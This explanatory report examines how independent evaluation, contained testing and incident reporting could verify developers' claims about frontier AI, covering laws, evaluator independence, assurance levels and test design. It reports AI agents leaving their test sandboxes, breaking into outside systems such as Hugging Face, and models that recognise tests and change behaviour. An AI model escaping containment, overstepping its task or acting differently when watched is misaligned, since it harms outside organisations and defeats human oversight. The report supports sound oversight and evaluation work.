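# Independent Evaluation, Contained Testing and Incident Reporting as Ways to Verify Frontier AI

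## What the three tools are meant to verify

Independent evaluation, contained testing and incident reporting are ways for people outside an AI company to check what it claims about its most capable models. The company starts with nearly all the evidence because it trains the model, runs most of the tests and keeps the logs that would show if a test went wrong. Members of the public who read its safety report have only the company's own account unless someone else has tested the model, inspected the place where it was tested or been told what failed.

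"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A developer is a company that trains such a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's 2025 frontier AI law, defines a frontier model more precisely as one trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The law places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains. Computing power is a stand-in for ability, so a model that reaches the same ability with less computing falls outside the definition.

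### The vocabulary of testing

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, and acts over many steps. An agent asked to find a flaw in a website reads the pages, writes and runs code, looks at the error and tries again. Engineers call the software around the model its scaffolding. Evaluators often test agents with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must find a string of text hidden in a target computer. Scoring is simple because the agent either produces the string or doesn't.

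Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model to show the most it can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, lists methods that include rewording the prompt, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks and building better scaffolding. Any of these may let a model succeed at a task it had failed. Elicitation can also inflate a score if the evaluator tunes the prompts on the same tasks used for scoring, so the institute keeps separate tasks for each.

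Safeguards-off testing removes the refusals and misuse filters that protect the public version, so that the test measures capability rather than willingness. Suppose a public model refuses 90 out of 100 hacking tasks and solves 6 of the other 10, for a score of 6%. Without refusals, it would score 60% if it did equally well on the tasks it had refused.

The test environment, or sandbox, is the set of computers, networks, accounts and tools used in the test. Containment means that a model's actions in the sandbox cannot affect anything outside it. An egress path is any route by which data or commands can leave. An open internet connection is an obvious example, but others are harder to spot. Engineers may let an agent that writes software install code packages through an internal server that passes its requests on to a public library. That server is an egress path. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents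 escaped through one, using a previously unknown flaw, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Three kinds of claim

Independent evaluation is testing by a body that the developer neither owns nor controls. It is meant to verify claims about what a model can do, such as a claim that it gives a novice little help with chemical weapons. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and that the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in advance.

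A score of 67% is only indirect evidence about the developer's claim, which concerns uplift, or how much more a person can do with the model than without it. To measure uplift directly, evaluators give some people the model and others only existing tools such as internet search, then compare how they do. Because automated tests don't make this comparison, the AI Security Institute cautions against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

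Evaluations are also better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network can break into networks of that kind, but if it fails, it may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have had too little time or used the wrong scaffolding. Anyone reading a reassuring result must therefore trust that the elicitation was good, that the version tested matches the version in use, and that the model behaves elsewhere as it did in the test. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings tested. Models that recognise a test and change their behaviour make this harder.

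Certified containment is meant to verify claims about how the developer or evaluator handles the model during testing, such as a claim that a hacking test ran in an isolated environment under constant watch. A qualified independent body inspects the environment against a published standard and formally states that it meets the standard. This is mostly a proposal. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor with an interest in the subject, describes looking for a suitable standard and finding almost nothing that scores the containment of a single sandbox. The closest match was a draft taxonomy from March 2026, still under review, which grades seven layers of defence, including the network boundary and the handling of credentials.

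Even with a certificate, a reader would have to trust that the environment's configuration had not changed between the inspection and the test. In one evaluation that Irregular, a private testing firm, ran for OpenAI, the model was told it had no internet access, but the environment was online. Spot checks often miss such faults when the faults rarely cause visible harm. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. If each case were a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would miss all three about 98% of the time. An inspection also offers limited protection against undiscovered software flaws.

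Incident reporting is meant to verify what a developer says about what has gone wrong, such as that it has had few incidents or has disclosed the serious ones. It puts these statements on record with an authority that can ask questions. The suit that California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November 2026 illustrates the gap that reporting might close. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times in tests, and that it had made only 27 cases public, about a third at most. These are allegations, and OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

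An incident report can contain only what the developer noticed, judged reportable and described candidly. Few reported incidents may mean that little went wrong or that nobody looked hard. Victims are not a reliable check either, because two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted after its review had not detected the intrusion themselves.

### Why the tools depend on one another

To measure a dangerous capability, an evaluator has to let the model use it. Testing whether an agent can break into a network means giving it a network to attack and the tools to do so, usually with its refusals switched off. The test environment then has to provide the restraint that the public version's safeguards would have provided. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) covers this kind of test and cautions against relying on prompts or built-in safeguards alone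 to manage the risk. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, treats the evaluation environment as part of the security boundary and points out that a benchmark score does not show how well the model is contained. A high score is still a reason for caution, because the skills that win a hacking exercise are the ones an agent would need to find a route out of the test environment.

Making a test more realistic can also make it harder to contain. The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used it against real targets outside their task. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, which reduced the British government's capacity to evaluate for some weeks. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*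 (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring, reassessed the design of its tests and become able to resume most of the work.

People outside the affected organisation learn of such failures through incident reporting, which can also show that seemingly separate cases are connected. Irregular said that the public disclosures from its customers all traced back to one underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. Customers who hear of the fault can check their own past runs, and inspectors can add it to their tests. Reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are useful in the same way.

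### Who does the checking

The developers discussed most here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Among private evaluators, METR, a nonprofit, tests what agents can do on their own and has begun to assess developers' monitoring. Apollo Research examines whether a model might covertly work against its developer's intentions, and whether the developer's safeguards would detect this. Irregular runs cybersecurity evaluations in test environments it supplies.

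The UK and US governments have their own institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. That access is fragile. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The American institute, long known as CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the institute evaluates models from within the Commerce Department on $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and has stopped publishing its research.

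The incident reports that matter most here go to two authorities. California's Office of Emergency Services receives them under SB 53. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and receives reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful ones.

### Law, voluntary practice and proposal in late 2026

Of the three tools, reporting has the strongest legal basis. Independent evaluation is common, but NPR found no law that requires a developer to accept it, and according to NPR, the AI Act only recommends it. California requires a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model, and the report must include the role of any third-party evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

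| Tool | In law | In voluntary practice | Proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent evaluation | Disclosure of evaluators' role (SB 53) | Pre-release testing by state institutes; developers' agreements with private evaluators | A legal duty to admit outside evaluators |
| Certified containment | No certification duty in SB 53 or the EU AI Act | Government guidance on test environments, without certificates | A published standard, competent inspectors and formal certificates |
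| Incident reporting | Duties under SB 53 and the EU AI Act | Public disclosures by developers; sharing of near misses with US agencies | A 72-hour rule for the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, in a Senate bill |

Many of the voluntary commitments are only months old. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised "deep access" to internal models and systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can limit what some assessors see and whom they may interview.

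On containment, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices in October. They define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they recommend restricting agents' network access to a strict list of permitted destinations, and checking that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent after an incident. UK AISI is developing best practice that could later inform formal standards, and states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements. Following all of this advice does not give an operator a certificate to show outsiders.

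### "Trust but verify"

California's "trust but verify" approach takes its name from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed it before the legislature passed SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives the fullest account of the reasoning. It starts from a dilemma about evidence. The technology changes so fast that legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy.

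Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. A large developer publishes a framework describing its governance, mitigations and cybersecurity practices, including how it assesses catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information. Government bodies are responsible for verification, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe them as having the power to check the companies' claims about risks and how well their practices work. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

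Critics argue that the law is stronger on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no robust requirement for third-party verification. It supports this criticism by quoting the California report, which says "Transparency alone is insufficient". The report drew that lesson from the tobacco industry, where companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. The criticism seems right about evaluation, because a duty to describe the role of *any* outside evaluator does not oblige a developer to have one.

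Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concede some of this. They call SB 53 a critical first step, and write that California must strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The attorney general's complaint suggests why getting that information matters. According to the complaint, the figure of more than 80 incidents came from what OpenAI told investigators, and the state had to open an investigation to get it.

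## Choosing an evaluator and protecting its independence

A developer seeking an outside evaluation usually picks the evaluator, sets the dates and agrees beforehand what will be made public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Two reports with the same main finding can therefore merit very different levels of trust, depending on who did the evaluation and what terms they accepted.

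### Four kinds of evaluator

Current evaluators are nonprofits, commercial firms and state institutes. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed adding a standards body that developers would jointly fund.

| Evaluator | Expertise | Access | Funding | Power to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit (METR, SecureBio) | Deep, in a few subjects | By agreement, often brief | Largely donations | Can publish, or refuse the terms |
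| Commercial firm (Accenture, Irregular) | Specialist skills or a large staff | By contract | Fees, usually from the developer | Reports to its client; publishes if the contract allows |
| State institute (UK AISI, CAISSI) | Technical teams with links to security agencies | Voluntary agreements | Taxes | Advises its government; cannot block a release itself |
| Industry-funded standards body (proposed) | A board of technical experts | Voluntary at first | Developers jointly | Could later keep a model off the US market |

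A state institute doesn't need a developer's money, but it reports to the government first. The AI Security Institute describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe AI systems are, and the public may learn less than ministers do. Nonprofits publish more freely, but many are small and can lose much of their work if one developer stops cooperating. A large consultancy has ample staff and many other clients, but it may also hope to sell the developer other services.

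A specialist is the natural choice for a narrow question, such as whether a model helps with virology. Judging a whole company takes knowledge of security, biology, machine learning and corporate governance, and no single organisation listed here covers all of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a lead auditor bring in subcontractors or form a consortium.

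Some critics reject outside evaluation altogether. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer who works with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, despite their claims. It also argues that their work shifts the burden of proof, so that outsiders have to show a model is dangerous when the developer ought to show it is safe. The objection is strong when a company presents a short test with no alarming result as clearance to release a model. It is a weaker argument for having no evaluators, since the public would then have only the developer's word. Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce, who chairs an evaluators' industry group, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

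### Terms to settle before the work starts

METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, a policy that covers its investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. It also reviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its free use of products that consume a lot of computing power, give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

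*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund. Each leading company would pay in, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is about $10 million for a company spending $19 billion and $50 million for one spending $100 billion. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an assessor that worked with only one company would have to rotate off after a set period. Assessors' fees would then not depend on their findings, but the developer would still control the assessors' access.

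**Other business with the developer.** Koivula and Tlaie cite as a warning Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Auditors had licences, published standards and legal liability, none of which AI evaluators yet have to the same degree.

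The closest parallel in AI is Accenture. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic named it as the first outside evaluator with employee-like access to the company. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies also have a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. When NPR asked about the potential conflict of interest, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it, and Anthropic did not respond.

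A critical report from Accenture could now damage a sales partnership as well as the evaluation contract, as it could have for Andersen. This doesn't show that Accenture will soften a finding. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms with embedded staff should have no other significant commercial business with the developer they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

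Conflicts can also be personal. An evaluator's staff may hold shares in a developer that once employed them, or hope to work for a developer next. The usual remedies are disclosure and a cooling-off period, which is a minimum wait before someone moves between an evaluator and a developer.

**Scope and time.** SecureBio, which tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. It cut back its assessment and received four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that evaluators often need 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues,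 2026) finds that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous.

The contract should also specify which questions the evaluator will answer and for whom. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 to determine whether it could speed up AI research. METR states in its summary that it did not assess whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals, but a reader who hears only that "METR evaluated the model" could easily assume it did. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four new assessors, will publish its findings, but ITPro notes that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes the work partly a service to the developer.

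In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what it had removed. Readers of such a summary cannot tell whether anything has been removed.

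Other agreements give the evaluator more say in what is published. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month project inside OpenAI. Apollo says OpenAI has agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

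Developers have secrets worth protecting, and publishing an unfixed security flaw would help attackers. A reasonable clause would restrict redactions to stated grounds such as security and trade secrets, let the evaluator disclose that it had redacted something and why, and set a date after which the developer could not delay publication.

A report should state what the evaluator could not check, including model versions it did not have, documents it requested but did not receive, and tests it dropped for lack of time. This is probably the most useful sentence in a report, and it reveals none of the developer's secrets. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that it had four days for its evaluation, so readers can discount its result accordingly.

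### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a great deal from a developer's staff, and a dispute in October 2026 showed how vulnerable those staff can be. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's response.

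The researchers say the reasons OpenAI gave for firing them were pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he added that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believed the real cause was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

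OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking up. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the three fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI added that they had done so more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". METR declined to comment.

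OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers' accounts are self-reported, so outsiders cannot tell which version is right. Either way, an employee who doesn't know what counts as a breach will tell an evaluator less. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a letter in which the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. The letter also recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

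An evaluation agreement can deal with much of this in advance by listing which staff may speak to the evaluator and what they may share, and by naming someone to rule quickly on doubtful cases. Written permission also protects the developer's secrets, because it makes a leak easier to recognise.

### AI Assurance Levels

An independent evaluator can still report only on what it had the access and time to examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports. They use "audit" to cover a company's practices as well as its models. The costs below are their rough estimates.

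| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | A conclusion it could support | What it could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several model versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Standard tests found no reliable help with new cyberattacks | Skills that need better elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
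| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to model internals; logs, safety documents, past incidents, staff interviews | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | No secret training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
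| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, it repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers are using, and compares written policy with what staff say happens.

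The higher levels also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an audit's findings are accurate for the part it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. A developer may run internal models with wider permissions than its public product. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran in the production ChatGPT setup. An audit of ChatGPT alone might have found little wrong during the summer when OpenAI's internal agents were breaking into other companies.

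AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can expose carelessness, but a company committing fraud like Enron's could pass them because both levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Independence requirements get stricter at each level. AAL-1 requires ordinary conflict disclosures, AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and limits on depending on one client, and AAL-3 requires that the money come from someone other than the company under audit. Accenture's current contract with Anthropic would not meet the AAL-3 funding requirement, however much access Accenture had.

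Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. SecureBio's four days were shorter than even a typical AAL-1 engagement. Nobody can yet deliver the top two levels. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that these might become feasible in early and late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if audits became routine. But they also propose a body to oversee AI auditors, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to supervise financial auditors.

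### What obliges a developer to use outsiders

Europe's strongest duty to use independent evaluators is in a code that developers choose to sign. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the evaluator need not be independent. Companies can sign the Act's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test such a model unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or unless they looked for a suitable evaluator and could not find one. This explains why NPR could describe outside evaluation in the EU as a recommendation, while Koivula and Tlaie write that the Code requires it in some cases. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so readers might disagree about whether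 four days is enough.

Illinois's SB 315 may go further than California's SB 53, which requires only disclosure. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework drawn from both and from New York's RAISE Act. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, lists "independent assessment and auditing" among its elements. The auditing element must have come from somewhere other than SB 53. If SB 315 requires audits, NPR's finding that no law requires outside evaluation is too broad.

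As first drafted, two California bills from 2025 would have the state designate or register evaluators without requiring developers to hire them. SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be optional, but a developer that obtained it would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it would also create demand for lenient certifiers. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency that also took reports of misconduct.

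The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but each can settle the access, the fee and the right to publish for itself. The pledge has had some effect, since OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its four assessment agreements of November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but argues that they fall short of a promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators with employee-level access.

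### Whether developers act on findings

Requiring developers to admit evaluators achieves little if developers can ignore them. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to count how often developers respond. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own published safety frameworks.

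Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response from the company that was specific, in proportion to the risk and explicitly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. They also found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

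The 86% measures what companies document in public, and they may have fixed more than they credited to outsiders. If they had quietly acted on half of the 154 findings, the share they acted on would be 102 out of 179, or 57%. The sample would also miss problems that evaluators raised privately and developers fixed before anyone published them. The researchers also had to judge which findings were serious and which responses were proportionate. Casper co-wrote both *Frontier AI Auditing* and the paper by Charnock and colleagues on widening evaluators' access, so he came to the study with a known position.

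Still, if nobody can connect a fix to a finding, the public can't verify that the evaluation worked. The study recommends formal mechanisms for response, remediation and follow-up, like those regulators use for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. The evaluation contract could include a simple version that sets a deadline for the developer to answer each serious finding in writing and requires a second test to confirm the fix.

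### Who could stop a release

Four American proposals and policies give different answers to what should happen when an evaluator finds something alarming before release.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a federal review of models' cyber capabilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) places the access window before public release, but the order places it a step earlier. The order also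 states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, criticised the order for leaving release decisions to the companies.

Others fear the reverse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) observes that the order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutional machinery. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that keeping the tests classified makes them more likely to become a de facto licensing system.

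The most serious objection to the order is that the NSA director both helps set a secret standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch errors. Secrecy is defensible because a published hacking benchmark would be easy to train for. The federation proposes keeping the standard secret but adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. The extra step would take time, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

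Hassabis modelled the plan he published in July on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices Wall Street firms under government oversight. TechCentral reports that developers would fund the new body and that independent experts would hold a majority on its board. The body would test models for cyber, biological and deception risks, among others. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

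Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that comparable international bodies worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties, and that voluntary compliance makes a standard "only a suggestion". Hassabis's plan in effect addresses this in its second stage, when passing the tests becomes compulsory. But it leaves enforcement unresolved, including how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. Companies that pay for the body would also have an interest in how soon its tests are declared ready.

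Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, comparable to the Federal Aviation Administration. Such an agency would answer Wheeler's objection, but it would also give the government a power it could abuse. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight and did not restore access for two weeks. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the government could now use such orders against any company that "becomes inconvenient".

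The best reply to that worry is that Washington can already force a model offline. It did so in the same episode, and according to Anthropic it acted without rules or a protocol. A statute could at least require the government to publish its grounds and allow an appeal. But neither a statute nor Hassabis's body would take away the export-control power unless Congress did so explicitly. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, has said that "there will not be an FDA for AI", which suggests that the administration would oppose a licensing agency.

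OpenAI's June blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI, as the American institute was then known, mandatory for the most capable models. The institute would recommend mitigations but have no power "to approve or block deployments". Ball supports this because a civilian agency, working mostly in the open, is less likely to turn into a licensing office. OpenAI asks for "meaningful accountability mechanisms" but doesn't make clear what should happen if the tests suggest a model is too dangerous to release. The Belfer figures give little reason to expect that companies will act on recommendations alone. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Mowshowitz objects that this could replace the states' protections with federal ones that nobody enforces.

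A power to recommend could still influence developers if the institute published its advice and courts could later consider whether a developer had ignored it. The institute would also need the resources to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so the institute's current $10 million a year would pay for at most ten, if it spent the money on nothing else.

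## Running a capability evaluation and reading the result

Once the developer and the evaluator have agreed on terms, they still have to decide what the outside work is for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member AI developers, lists three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The evaluator may rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, review whether those tests measure the right thing, or check the whole argument from the results to the safety claim. In robustness work, the evaluator examines the claim with methods it chooses itself, which can include attacks on the model's safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks.

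Supplementing the developer's team helps outside readers least, because an evaluator who fills a gap in that team may not be checking any claim. A rerun of the developer's test catches coding errors and results that depend on the wording of a prompt, but it repeats any poor choice of tasks. The steps below therefore follow an evaluator who designs their own test. Someone confirming a developer's results would follow the same steps to look for mistakes.

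### From a harm to a set of tasks

The evaluator starts by describing the harm precisely enough to test. For example, "an agent takes over a company's network by itself once an attacker has given it a way in" shows which steps are hard and what success would look like, while "cyber risk" is too broad. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this risk modelling. The aim is to define in advance which results would put a model over a capability threshold, the point at which a capability could lead to severe harm and should trigger some action.

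Evaluators then choose tasks that represent the hard steps. They can't let a model attack a real company or help a novice grow a real pathogen, so most tasks are proxies, and experts in the field have to judge whether the proxies are good. A microbiology quiz, for example, may measure general knowledge and miss the laboratory skill that holds most novices back. The tasks also need to cover a range of areas. AISI has found that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

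The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of assessment, which differ mainly in how much of the path to harm they cover.

| Assessment | What the evaluator does | Reassuring result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative | Compares the model's benchmark scores with those of a model already assessed | It scores consistently lower than a model judged safe to release | Benchmarks connect only indirectly to real harm |
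| Bottleneck | Tests a skill that experts believe attackers lack, such as laboratory technique | The model can't supply the skill | Experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, or a second model may supply the skill |
| Threat simulation | Plays out a large part of the attack in a safe setting, sometimes comparing people with and without the model | The model adds little to the chance of success | High cost; the setting removes some obstacles that real attackers face |

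A relative assessment takes days and a bottleneck assessment up to a couple of weeks. Threat simulations need so many resources that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model. Developers often use relative assessments to decide which models need more testing. This is sensible if they test every doubtful case further, since missing a dangerous capability is far worse than running an unnecessary test. Relative assessments become less reliable near a threshold, because a small gain on a benchmark may be a real step towards the harm.

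AISI prepares as much as it can before the model arrives, including the tasks, scoring rules, analysis plan and a draft of the report. This preregistration makes it harder to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results. One drawback, the Forum points out, is that testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. An evaluator can still change the plan if it records each change and the reason.

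### Getting the model's best performance

The evaluator needs the version of the model that the developer will release and another with the refusals removed. METR (2026) had both when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. Some developers are exploring whether they can test an earlier snapshot and use automated checks to show that later training changed little. The Forum considers those checks unreliable so far.

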